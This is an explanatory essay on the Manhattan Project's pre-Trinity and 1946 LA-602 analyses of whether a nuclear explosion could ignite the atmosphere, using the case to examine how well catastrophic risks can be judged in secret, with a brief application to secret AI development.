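# The Manhattan Project's assessment of atmospheric ignition, and what it shows about judging catastrophic risk in secret

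## What was the fear, and why do people still argue about it?

Atmospheric ignition is a hypothetical disaster in which the heat of a nuclear explosion starts a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air, mainly between nitrogen nuclei, that spreads around the planet. Physicists considered the possibility in the summer of 1942, while working out how to build atomic bombs for what became the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme of the Second World War. They concluded that it could not happen. The project tested its first bomb, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, and the air did not ignite. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb. The report is usually called by its number, LA-602.

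The word "ignition" is slightly misleading, because the feared reaction was nuclear rather than chemical. It would have changed the nuclei of atoms and released roughly a million times as much energy per atom as a flame, which only rearranges their outer electrons.

### The physics behind the question

An atomic nucleus is made of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. In fission, a neutron splits a very heavy nucleus, such as uranium-235. The pieces fly apart with great energy, along with a few neutrons that split further nuclei. A bomb needs this chain reaction to scale up by more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Fission needs no heat to start, because a nucleus does not repel an uncharged neutron. It cannot spread through the surrounding air, because air contains almost no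 uranium or plutonium.

In fusion, two light nuclei join and rearrange into more stable ones, which releases energy. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, and the protons and neutrons in nitrogen are bound less tightly than those in carbon or oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei in the air could therefore, in principle, turn into one carbon nucleus and one oxygen nucleus and release energy.

The Coulomb barrier, the electric repulsion that two nuclei must overcome before they can touch, keeps the fuel inert. It grows with the product of the two charges and falls with the distance at which the nuclei meet. Physicists measure it in electron-volts, where one electron-volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. In millions of electron-volts, the barrier is about 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / r, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of protons and r is the distance in femtometres (millionths of a billionth of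 a metre). Nitrogen has seven protons, so the product is 49, compared with 1 for two hydrogen nuclei. If two nitrogen nuclei touch at about 8 femtometres, the barrier is nearly 9 million electron-volts.

Nuclei get over a barrier by moving fast, and they move faster in a hotter gas. This is why physicists also give temperatures in electron-volts, with one electron-volt corresponding to about 11,600 degrees. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the peak temperature inside a fission weapon as several tens of millions of degrees, or a few thousand electron-volts, against about 5,000 °C for ordinary explosives. The nitrogen barrier corresponds to roughly 100 billion degrees.

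Those numbers don't rule out ignition, though they make the danger look absurd. In a hot gas, a few particles move much faster than the average. Quantum mechanics also lets a nucleus tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, with a probability that rises steeply with energy. The centre of the Sun, at about 15 million degrees, is cooler than a bomb and far too cool for hydrogen nuclei to climb their own much lower barrier, but they fuse there anyway.

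How often fusion happens depends partly on the cross section, which one can picture as the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Its unit is the barn, which is 100 square femtometres. If every collision that brought two nitrogen nuclei into contact led to a reaction, the cross section would be about 2 barns, the area of a disc 8 femtometres in radius. The true figure could be far smaller, and in the 1940s no one had measured it. Multiplying the cross section by the speed of the nuclei and by the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre gives the number of reactions each nucleus undergoes per second. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it.

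### How a fission bomb raised it

The worry grew out of a plan to cause fusion on purpose. In 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos. One of their subjects was the weapon that later became the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) until it fused. One day, as the physicist Hans Bethe recalled to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller came into the office and asked what the same explosion would do to the air. It was a fair question to put to that group. They believed at the time that liquid deuterium might be very easy to light, and if a bomb could light one collection of light nuclei, somebody had to say why it would not light another. (Deuterium later proved very hard to light, which is reassuring about nitrogen, but they did not know that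 yet.)

Oppenheimer took the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the group began studying it. The risk was unlike any earlier engineering risk because nobody could run a small trial first, and a single test by any country would have put every country at risk.

The fear became public after the bomb did. Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there had been much public discussion of a chain reaction in the atmosphere, that thoughtful scientists had raised the same concern about water before the Navy's planned tests, and that at least one work of fiction had extended the idea to the solid Earth. He called the concern "very well taken". Decades later he told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense". The two remarks are compatible, because a concern can deserve careful study and still turn out to be unfounded, but people who retell the story tend to include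 only one of them.

### Why secrecy is supposed to spoil such judgments

The episode still matters because it bears on a wider argument about classified risk assessments, which people with security clearance make and outsiders cannot review. The pessimistic view is that secrecy removes the checks that normally catch mistakes.

An error in a risk calculation goes uncorrected until someone competent who has access to the work notices it and is willing to speak up. Secrecy reduces the number of such people. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a given mistake. Three independent reviewers will all miss it about a third of the time, while thirty will all miss it about once in 44,000 times. Real reviewers are never that independent, especially if they trained together and share assumptions, so these figures overstate how reliably both large groups and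 small, close-knit ones catch mistakes.

Compartmentalization adds another problem. People in a secret project learn only what their own task requires, so someone who knows that a measurement is shaky may never learn that a safety argument rests on it. People building something in a war or a race are also under pressure to go ahead, which gives them reasons to find the reassuring answer convincing. Ord notes that the physicists who did the ignition calculations were open to motivated thinking because their country stood to gain greatly from the bomb, and that wartime secrecy kept external reviewers away. He adds that a typical academic paper gets more outside review than these calculations did.

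The wartime bomb projects offer some evidence for the pessimists. German scientists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, rejected it for reactors, and never discovered the mistake. The American programme spent two years without considering the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb needs. Ord, who collects these cases, treats them as failures to re-check an easy step. They caused delays but endangered nobody, so they are only indirect evidence about safety work. They also offer slight evidence against the pessimists, because the British programme, itself secret, corrected the Americans about fast neutrons, and the Americans corrected a British error about graphite. A second secret team can partly substitute for an open literature, provided the two teams are allowed to talk.

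The same worry now drives objections to building advanced AI in secret. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people would judge whether the most capable systems are trustworthy. It cites the ignition calculation as a precedent for their arguments, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

### What a counterexample has to show

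The Manhattan Project's physicists worked in secret and under pressure, and they correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Whether their success refutes pessimism about judging catastrophic risk in secret depends on what the pessimist claims.

A single sound assessment made in secret is enough to disprove the claim that secrecy makes sound assessment impossible. Few people hold that view when pressed, though many slogans imply it. The more defensible claim is that secrecy makes assessment less reliable. Because that claim is about how often assessments go wrong, a single success is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that open assessments are right 95% of the time, and that someone is evenly split between thinking secret ones do just as well and thinking they are right only 75% of the time. Learning of one secret assessment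 that was right should raise that person's confidence that secrecy does no harm from 50% to only about 56%.

A case can be stronger evidence than this if we can see why it went well, but what it is evidence for then depends on the details. If the physicists who checked the danger were free to argue with one another and knew everything relevant, compartmentalization did not really constrain them. Their success would then be evidence that a secret project can exempt some of its work from its own rules, not that people can reason well under compartmentalization.

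There is also a trap in the word "right". The air cannot ignite, so a team that had skipped the calculation entirely would have tested its bomb just as safely. The world's survival therefore says nothing about how good the physicists' reasoning was. Three things need keeping apart:

- Whether the conclusion was correct is a matter of physics: can a bomb ignite the air or not?
- Whether the method was sound depends on what the physicists did and knew at the time, and on whether their way of working would have exposed the danger if the danger had been real.
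- Whether the decision to test was legitimate depends on who made it, on whose behalf, and on how much remaining doubt they were entitled to accept for everyone else.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. People often reach true conclusions by bad methods, and a careful calculation does not by itself give anyone the right to act on it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the last point with a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström concedes that giving every affected person a veto would stop nearly all large projects, so he calls instead for democratic consent by a well-informed public.

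A team working in secret is at a disadvantage but may still calculate a risk well. Legitimacy is a separate problem, because the public cannot give informed consent to a project it does not know exists. Robert Bacher, who had helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, made a related complaint about the hydrogen bomb in a March 1950 talk, excerpted at the front of *The Hell Bomb*. He attacked the "fallacy that in secrecy there is security" and argued that citizens cannot decide intelligently without information.

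### One story, told in opposite ways

Much of the present disagreement comes from people answering different questions on that list while appearing to answer the same one.

Nick Whitaker's essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* praises the physicists' care in stopping to check, even in a wartime race, whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. "Security mindset" is a term from computer security for the habit of asking how a thing could be made to fail. Whitaker is praising their method, and he allows that Ord may be right that one should never bet the fate of the world.

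Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presented the episode as reckless. He said that physicists showed only after Trinity why ignition was impossible, and that "we should do better" with new technologies. His remark appeared in Axios' *The dire lessons of the first nuclear bomb test* (2020), and CSET republished it.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, drew a similar lesson in July 2026 when commenting on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose signatories ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the signatories. Zhao said that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere's oxygen (the concern was actually nitrogen) and ran the test anyway, and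 that rivalry with China could push AI developers into similar risks. His comment is copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). He mainly criticizes the decision to run the test and the competition behind it.

Ord considers the assessment closer to a partial success. He thinks it "great" that top scientists put real effort into checking, but regrets the conditions they worked under. He also doubts that one nation, "let alone a handful of scientists", should have decided for humanity that the checking had been thorough enough.

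These readings would be almost compatible if some of them didn't also disagree about what happened. Matheny says the calculations came after the test. Häggström, who also describes the test as a gamble, says they came before it and ended in doubt, but the doubtful sentence he quotes is from LA-602, which dates from thirteen months after Trinity. Bethe remembered doing a calculation himself in 1942 and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Whether the test was a gamble depends largely on what the physicists had worked out by the morning of July 16, 1945.

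## Who examined the danger before the first test, and what did they find?

At least two physicists worked on the problem during the war. Bethe made a quick estimate at Berkeley in 1942, and Emil Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos. Both concluded that the air would not ignite. No wartime write-up of either calculation seems to be public, so what is known comes from a few documents and from memories that the participants recorded up to 49 years later.

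### Berkeley, July 1942

The meeting itself is well documented. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023), which drew on the Los Alamos archives, dates it to July 1942 and lists Oppenheimer's guests as Bethe, Teller, Konopinski, Robert Serber, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson. Their task was to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to the traditional account, they quickly decided it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb, which Teller had been thinking about since Enrico Fermi suggested the idea in 1941.

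Oppenheimer summarized the discussions in a memorandum dated August 20, 1942. In the passages that Chadwick and colleagues describe, he explained how reactions in deuterium fuel would produce tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which would then fuse with more deuterium and release extra energy. These passages show that the group was thinking hard about fusion that summer, but not that anyone had asked whether the air could ignite.

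The group came away far too confident about the hydrogen bomb. They believed they had found a method that was "guaranteed to work", but it took another decade to build one. For judging the risk of atmospheric ignition, though, this mistake was in the safe direction, because people who overestimate how easily a bomb will ignite deuterium are more likely to overestimate the danger from nitrogen than to miss it.

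Teller's question about the air is known only from people's memories. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, published a comment by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who places the question just after Teller's presentation on the hydrogen bomb. Accounts differ on whether Teller brought a calculation or only a question. Bethe described a question in his 1991 interview with Horgan, but in an interview nine years earlier, which Philip Ball quotes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), he mentioned finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Ord, who follows the historian Richard Rhodes, writes that a runaway reaction had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were very conservative. "Unjustified" and "conservative" may well describe the same assumptions, since Teller could have deliberately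 chosen values that made the danger look large.

Bethe's two interviews also differ in mood. In 1991 he recalled that the question "caused great excitement" and that Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility. In 1982 he said "I didn't believe it from the first minute", and added that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to consult anyone outside the group. Perhaps only the others were excited. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject by then and was playing down the effort that went into it and the concern that remained in 1945. Wellerstein partly agrees with Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that the physicists had been more worried than they later admitted.

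Late memories of Berkeley can be accurate. In a 1986 interview, Konopinski said that he had proposed tritium as a fuel because he knew from pre-war work that it reacted more readily than deuterium alone. Chadwick and colleagues at first assumed that he had misremembered, because nobody measured that reaction directly until 1943. Then they found a neglected 1938 paper in which Arthur Ruhlig, who had probably known Konopinski at the University of Michigan, inferred that the reaction was very likely. Teller, writing in 1955, had called Konopinski's proposal "a mere guess". Konopinski seems to have been right and Teller wrong, even though Konopinski was recalling the events after 44 years and Teller after 13.

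Bethe's memory for dates was worse. He told Horgan that Compton had given an interview about the danger in perhaps 1947 or 1948, but the interview was in 1959. The participants seem most reliable on what the physics question was, less reliable on when things happened, and least reliable on how worried everyone had been.

### Bethe's estimate

Bethe said he worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. This question of tunnelling through the Coulomb barrier was close to his specialty, since he had explained a few years earlier which fusion reactions power the Sun. By his account, the answer quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer.

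He gave Horgan no numbers, but modern textbook formulas can be used to make an estimate of this kind. The inside of a fission explosion is typically at about 50 million degrees, or 4,300 electron-volts. In air at that temperature, faster collisions are more likely to lead to tunnelling but are also rarer, so most of the few nitrogen fusions would come from collisions at about 420,000 electron-volts, which is still only a twentieth of the barrier. Roughly one collision in 10⁴¹ has that much energy, and each of those has about one chance in 10⁶² of getting through.

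The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ nitrogen nuclei. Even if all of it stayed at 50 million degrees for the age of the universe, the expected number of fusions would be far below one.

The rate of nitrogen fusion climbs very steeply with temperature, so the danger depends on how hot the air could get. In the early days of Los Alamos, physicists estimated that deuterium would ignite at about 400 million degrees, so a hydrogen bomb would have to be at least that hot. Even if the whole atmosphere were at that temperature, nitrogen fusion would give off less power than a household light bulb, so ignition can fairly be called "incredibly unlikely".

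An estimate like this is persuasive because its conclusion would hold even if the cross section were wrong by a factor of a million. But it takes the temperature as given, so it would no longer apply if some part of the air got much hotter than anyone expected, or if a few nuclei came out of the explosion with far more energy than the rest. Removing that doubt required showing that the reaction would die out at any temperature, by comparing the energy that fusion supplies with the energy that hot air loses. That is a longer calculation, and nobody has claimed that Bethe did it in 1942.

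### Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan

Without waiting for the estimate, Oppenheimer telephoned Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday in Michigan, and took a train east to see him. They talked by Otsego Lake, where nobody could overhear. This account comes from Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Wiescher and Langanke point out that Compton was a good person to ask because he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which affects how a very hot gas cools.

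Wiescher and Langanke date the trip to the summer of 1942. Ball, in Nautilus, dates it to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer setting out from Los Alamos. The earlier date is almost certainly right:

- Bethe remembered Oppenheimer leaving during the Berkeley meeting and coming back to find the matter more or less settled.
- In 1942 Compton was Oppenheimer's superior. By July 1943 Oppenheimer was directing Los Alamos and answered to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the whole project, so Compton was no longer the obvious person to warn.
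- Compton recalled Oppenheimer presenting the fusion of light nuclei as a fresh discovery. Ball calls this a little odd, since physicists had known for years that light nuclei could fuse. It is harder to explain in July 1943 than in 1942, because by then a conference at Los Alamos had already discussed the hydrogen bomb as an established proposal.

The two men's decision is less clear. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the two men concluded that further experiments would be needed to confirm that the air was safe. According to Ball, they saw no choice but to keep working on the bomb, for fear of a German one, while trying to work out how large the risk was. Both versions draw on Compton's recollections. If the two men did want experiments on nitrogen, they did not get them before the first test. The first measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse came from an accelerator that Oak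 Ridge National Laboratory built in the early 1950s.

Compton seems to have stayed worried for much longer than the theorists. Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine article popularized his best-known remark on the subject, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind, along with the much-disputed figure of three chances in a million. Bethe later said that Buck, a novelist with no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. But Ball notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, so misunderstanding can't explain her whole account.

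Bethe gave Horgan another explanation, that Compton had never seen his estimate, let alone Konopinski's better calculations. If so, the warning went up the chain of command in person and within days, but the detailed reasons for thinking it mistaken never followed. Bethe had a motive for saying this, since it explains away a distinguished colleague's alarm, but such a failure is believable in a project that discouraged people from circulating papers.

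### The same worry in Germany

A related question, about fission, came up in Germany in 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his 1970 memoir that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes an exchange among Speer, Heisenberg and Hitler. In the passage that Ord reproduces, however, Speer talked to the physicists and then reported to Hitler, who was not pleased at the thought of the earth becoming "a glowing star" and sometimes joked about it. Ball rejects the popular story that Hitler turned down the bomb for this reason, because the German physicists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets. Nothing in Speer's account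 suggests that anyone in Germany did a calculation.

### Konopinski's work at Los Alamos

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. Bethe recalled that Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, whom Bethe called "a very good calculator".

Wiescher and Langanke describe Konopinski as Teller's graduate student, which can't be right. By their own account, Teller arrived in the United States in 1935, and Konopinski was at the University of Michigan in the early 1930s. Chadwick and colleagues name George Uhlenbeck as his thesis adviser there and add that he later held a research fellowship under Bethe. His background matters somewhat to how independent the check was. Konopinski was an established physicist who had been present at the Berkeley discussions, not a student checking his supervisor's work. But he had close ties to both Teller, who had raised the question, and Bethe, who had already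 answered it.

Bethe said that Konopinski and a colleague, whose name is inaudible on the tape, wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled the question. One of the papers is presumably LA-602, which came after the Trinity test and so isn't evidence of what anyone knew at the time.

Popular accounts often blur the distinction between LA-602 and the reasoning that preceded the test. In Nautilus, Ball goes straight from Bethe's 1942 objections to LA-602 without giving its date, and most readers would take the report for a wartime document. Inside Science gives the right year but presents the report as a summary of the relevant calculations, directly after describing what physicists knew in 1945. Wellerstein is more careful. He thinks the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar to the report's, but he doesn't know that it was the same.

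Wellerstein also guesses that an outsider's complaint may have helped prompt the careful write-up in LA-602. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe about the Navy's coming tests in the Pacific, one of them under water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he feared that if scientists seemed casual about even a tiny risk of catastrophe, the public might turn against science altogether. The letter went on to Groves, and LA-602 followed five months later.

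Sources also disagree about when the government declassified LA-602. Ball gives 1973, Wiescher and Langanke give 1979, and neither explains the date. The date matters for understanding a later dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in 1975 and Bethe replied the next year. If the report was released in 1973, Dudley could in principle have checked the argument himself, but if it was still classified until 1979, he and the magazine's readers had to rely on Bethe's account of what it contained.

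### The morning of the test

In the most famous anecdote about the danger, Fermi jokingly offered, just before the Trinity test, to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. In another version, the bet was on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have taken the bet. Nobody could have collected on a bet that the world would end, so Fermi's odds would not be evidence of what he believed, even if someone had written them down. People still sometimes retell the story as a sign that the physicists were gambling.

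There is better evidence that the joking happened. James Conant, a chemist and Groves's technical adviser, watched the explosion and described it in his notes on the test. He had expected a quick flash. When the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, he first thought that something had gone wrong. He wondered whether the air had ignited, an idea he described as "once discussed as a possibility" and as the subject of a joke minutes before.

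Conant's phrase "once discussed" suggests that by July 1945 he regarded the question as an old one that others had dealt with. His fright suggests that he had accepted the answer without firmly grasping the reasons for it. It would be unfair to read much into his reaction to the brightest light he had ever seen, but it fits what Bethe said about Compton. Conant and Compton, two of the project's most senior scientists, knew about the danger, and neither seems to have been fully at ease with the argument for dismissing it.

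Bethe said the danger never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried about the initiator, the small device that supplies the first neutrons, because he had helped to design it and a failure would have made the test a fizzle.

### What evidence survives of a calculation before Trinity?

The physicists had almost certainly reached a reasoned conclusion before the test. They very probably also had some calculation of the energy balance that went beyond Bethe's estimate. Nobody has produced a copy, so it is unknown how thorough the calculation was.

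The best evidence is a letter Teller wrote to Fermi on October 31, 1945, three and a half months after Trinity and almost ten months before LA-602. Teller was answering likely questions about the hydrogen bomb, including whether it could ignite the atmosphere. He replied that careful calculations had ruled this out completely. He added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the conclusions had been "based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts".

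Wellerstein warns against taking this admission at face value. Teller wanted support for the hydrogen bomb, and making the earlier test sound riskier made his new assurances sound firmer. That is a good reason to doubt his comparison of the risks, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there had been conclusions before Trinity, because Teller mentioned them in passing to Fermi, who had been at Los Alamos and would have known if they were invented. The letter also shows that Teller could be too reassuring. He told Fermi that energy would be no more concentrated in a hydrogen bomb than in an atomic one, but LA-602, which he co-wrote, warned that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous because it would lose less of its energy as radiation.

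Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, agreed, telling Horgan that it was "absolutely clear" before the test that the air would not ignite. But his wording grew stronger over the years. Time reported that he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee soon after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In his 1976 reply to Dudley, quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that it "is simply impossible". Later research gave him some grounds for the stronger wording, but the earlier statement is the better guide to how physicists talked about the danger around the time of the test.

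There may also have been a wartime report. Wellerstein has come across references to an unpublished paper on the subject that Konopinski and Teller wrote in 1943, numbered LA-001, but he has not seen it. He finds the number suspicious because LA-1 is the *Los Alamos Primer*, the notes of Serber's introductory lectures to new staff in April 1943. Somebody may have copied the wrong number into a footnote. A 1943 paper would fit Bethe's memory of "one or two" papers, but the references are not enough to establish that it existed.

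The philosopher David Hawkins completed the project's official technical history in 1947, and Ball quotes it in Nautilus. Hawkins wrote that physicists had given the danger "the most careful attention" early in the project, and he described the calculation in his account of the April 1943 conference. The physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei always underwent the most energetic reaction open to them, and that the cross section was as large as theory allowed. Under those assumptions, the reaction would still lose more energy than it produced at every temperature. At three million electron-volts, nearly a hundred times hotter than the expected ignition point of deuterium, it fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

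Hawkins finished writing after LA-602 appeared, but his factor of 60 probably comes from older and simpler work rather than from LA-602's result projected back onto 1943. In LA-602 the electrons in the hot air stay much cooler than the nuclei, and cooler electrons radiate less. With the largest cross section, that method gives a margin of only about 2 or 3 at three million electron-volts. A rough calculation that makes the electrons as hot as the nuclei gives about 50, which is close to Hawkins's figure.

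This does not prove that the older work came before Trinity, since the Navy's plans had revived the question by early 1946. But Hawkins dated it to the early period of the project, and Teller's letter implies that something of the kind existed by 1945. If the physicists relied on this calculation at the test, they reached the right conclusion but overestimated the safety margin. At a temperature of three million electron-volts, they would have believed the safety factor was 60, when a better treatment of the electrons would have given 2 or 3. The error put nobody in danger, because no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near that temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller discovered it only when they redid the calculation more carefully.

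## How does the 1946 report argue that the air cannot ignite?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusion would release energy in very hot air with how fast the air would radiate it away. They found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, even if nitrogen nuclei reacted at the highest plausible rate. They also estimated how much air a bomb would have to heat before a reaction had any chance of spreading, and no bomb then planned could heat nearly that much. Either result alone would rule out ignition by the bombs of 1946.

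### The condition for spreading

If nitrogen were already fusing in one patch of air, fast particles from that patch would heat the air next to it. The reaction would spread only if the heated air produced energy faster than it lost it. Otherwise, the air would cool, its nuclei would slow down, and the reaction would stop.

Fusion energy starts as the motion of the new nuclei. Their collisions with other nuclei keep the air hot and help the reaction continue. But some of the energy also goes to electrons, which at these temperatures have separated from their atoms. The electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. According to LA-602, this radiation, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"), is the main way that hot air loses energy. Air is so transparent to the X-rays that they escape the hot region instead of warming it.

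The inside of a star doesn't have this problem because, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, stellar matter is so opaque that radiation takes millions of years to escape the Sun. Nuclei, electrons and radiation there reach the same temperature, and a slow reaction is enough to keep them hot.

The three physicists argued that even a region of burning air large enough to trap its own radiation would not keep burning, because filling a space with radiation at high temperatures takes an enormous amount of energy. A simple calculation supports this. If every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air fused and none of the energy escaped, radiation would hold nearly all of it, and the temperature would settle at only about 17 million degrees. At that temperature, which is close to that of the Sun's centre, nitrogen nuclei practically never fuse.

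### How much energy fusion could supply

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measured cross section for nitrogen, and they dealt with the gap by "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". This makes LA-602 a bounding argument, which takes the most dangerous plausible value for each unknown and shows that the disaster still does not follow. A bounding argument doesn't need accurate inputs. It needs inputs that err in a known direction, and it gives an answer only if the result is still reassuring after all the exaggeration. (Had the gains come out larger than the losses, the physicists would have learned very little, because the exaggerations might have been to blame.)

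They started with the energy of each reaction. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways:

- They can form a single silicon nucleus and a gamma ray, which releases the most energy, about 27 MeV (millions of electron-volts). Reactions of this type are rare, though, and the gamma ray would carry its energy out of the hot air.
- They can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. LA-602 puts the energy at 17.7 MeV, and modern tables of nuclear masses give about 17.2.
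- They can rearrange into carbon and oxygen, which releases only about 10.5 MeV.

There are other outcomes too, some of which produce protons or neutrons. The physicists assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

The 1946 report uses the upper figure for the cross section, about 2 barns, at which every nuclear collision causes a reaction, and does the calculation in two versions. The more pessimistic version keeps the cross section at 2 barns at every energy, as if the Coulomb barrier did not exist. The more realistic version uses 2 barns only for collisions energetic enough to clear the barrier, which the report puts at about 8.5 MeV. Below that energy, the cross section shrinks along with the probability of tunnelling. Wiescher and Langanke note that later measurements put the true figure below 2 barns.

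With a constant cross section, the energy that fusion produces each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section σ is 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The formula includes a factor of one half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, 6% of the speed of light. Each nucleus would then react about once every 7 millionths of a second, and fusion would supply about 1.3 million MeV per nucleus per second.

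The tunnelling version of the production estimate is harder because it requires averaging the reaction rate over the full range of speeds in the hot gas. Teller already knew this method well from another problem. According to Wiescher and Langanke, he and the physicist George Gamow first used it in 1938 to calculate how fast nuclei react inside stars, and Bethe arrived at it independently.

Air contains other possible fuels besides nitrogen. Oxygen and argon are much more stable and would yield comparatively little, but protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen, needed more care. Air usually contains little hydrogen, but an explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, and two-thirds of the atoms in steam are hydrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that protons would still not make things worse than they had already assumed. A proton is small, so its cross section with nitrogen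 should be about 1 barn at most. Only two of its reactions with nitrogen release enough energy to matter, and one of those needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than 0.4% of natural nitrogen.

They also asked whether the particles from one reaction might hit fresh nitrogen and react again before slowing down, as neutrons do in a fission bomb. Physicists had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen and measured a cross section of only about an eighth of a barn, even at the energies where it reacted most readily. Protons should behave much like neutrons. Since the main calculation already used 2 barns for nitrogen on nitrogen, these secondary reactions would add little to a figure that was already too high.

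### How fast the hot air would lose it

Bremsstrahlung depends on how hot the electrons are, and they would be much cooler than the nuclei. Particles exchange energy most easily with others of similar mass. A nitrogen nucleus is about 26,000 times as heavy as an electron, so the fusion products share their energy with other nuclei quickly and with electrons slowly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore used separate temperatures for the nuclei and the electrons.

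The report calculates the electron temperature by balancing the rate at which electrons gain energy from the nuclei against the rate at which they radiate it away. The nuclei heat the electrons faster when the gap between their temperatures is larger. But as the electrons get hotter, they pass each nucleus too quickly to pick up much energy, so the heating slows while their radiation increases. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

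For electrons moving well below the speed of light, the balance has a simple form. The heating is proportional to (Tₙ − Tₑ) / Tₑ^(3/2), where Tₙ is the temperature of the nuclei and Tₑ that of the electrons, and the radiation is proportional to the square root of Tₑ. With modern values for the constants, setting the two equal gives roughly

Tₑ² = 0.044 × (Tₙ − Tₑ)

with both temperatures in MeV. If the nuclei are at 1 MeV, the electrons settle at about 0.19 MeV. Electrons this hot move at a large fraction of the speed of light, where they radiate more strongly than the simple formula allows, so the true balance is slightly lower, at 0.17 MeV. The correction matters more as the air gets hotter. With the nuclei at 10 MeV, it brings the electrons down from 0.64 MeV to a little under 0.5.

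The margin in LA-602 is so far below Hawkins's factor of 60 probably because the physicists gave the electrons their own, lower temperature. They deserve credit for making a change that weakened their own case.

### The safety factor

The safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. A reaction can sustain itself only if the factor falls below 1. The table gives a rough recalculation of the factor, using modern textbook formulas and LA-602's assumptions. The rates are in millions of MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus.

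| Temperature of nuclei | Temperature of electrons | Energy lost | Energy produced at a constant 2 barns | Safety factor at a constant 2 barns | Safety factor with tunnelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 0.17 MeV | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2.0 | about 400 |
| 3 MeV | 0.28 MeV | 1.4 | 0.73 | 1.9 | about 7 |
| 10 MeV | 0.47 MeV | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | about 2 |

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found a slightly smaller margin of safety. They reported in their abstract that the safety factor falls rapidly as the temperature rises, reaching a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, and called this the "only disquieting feature" of their findings. The difference between 1.6 and about 2 is no larger than one would expect from different approximations for how fast nuclei heat electrons.

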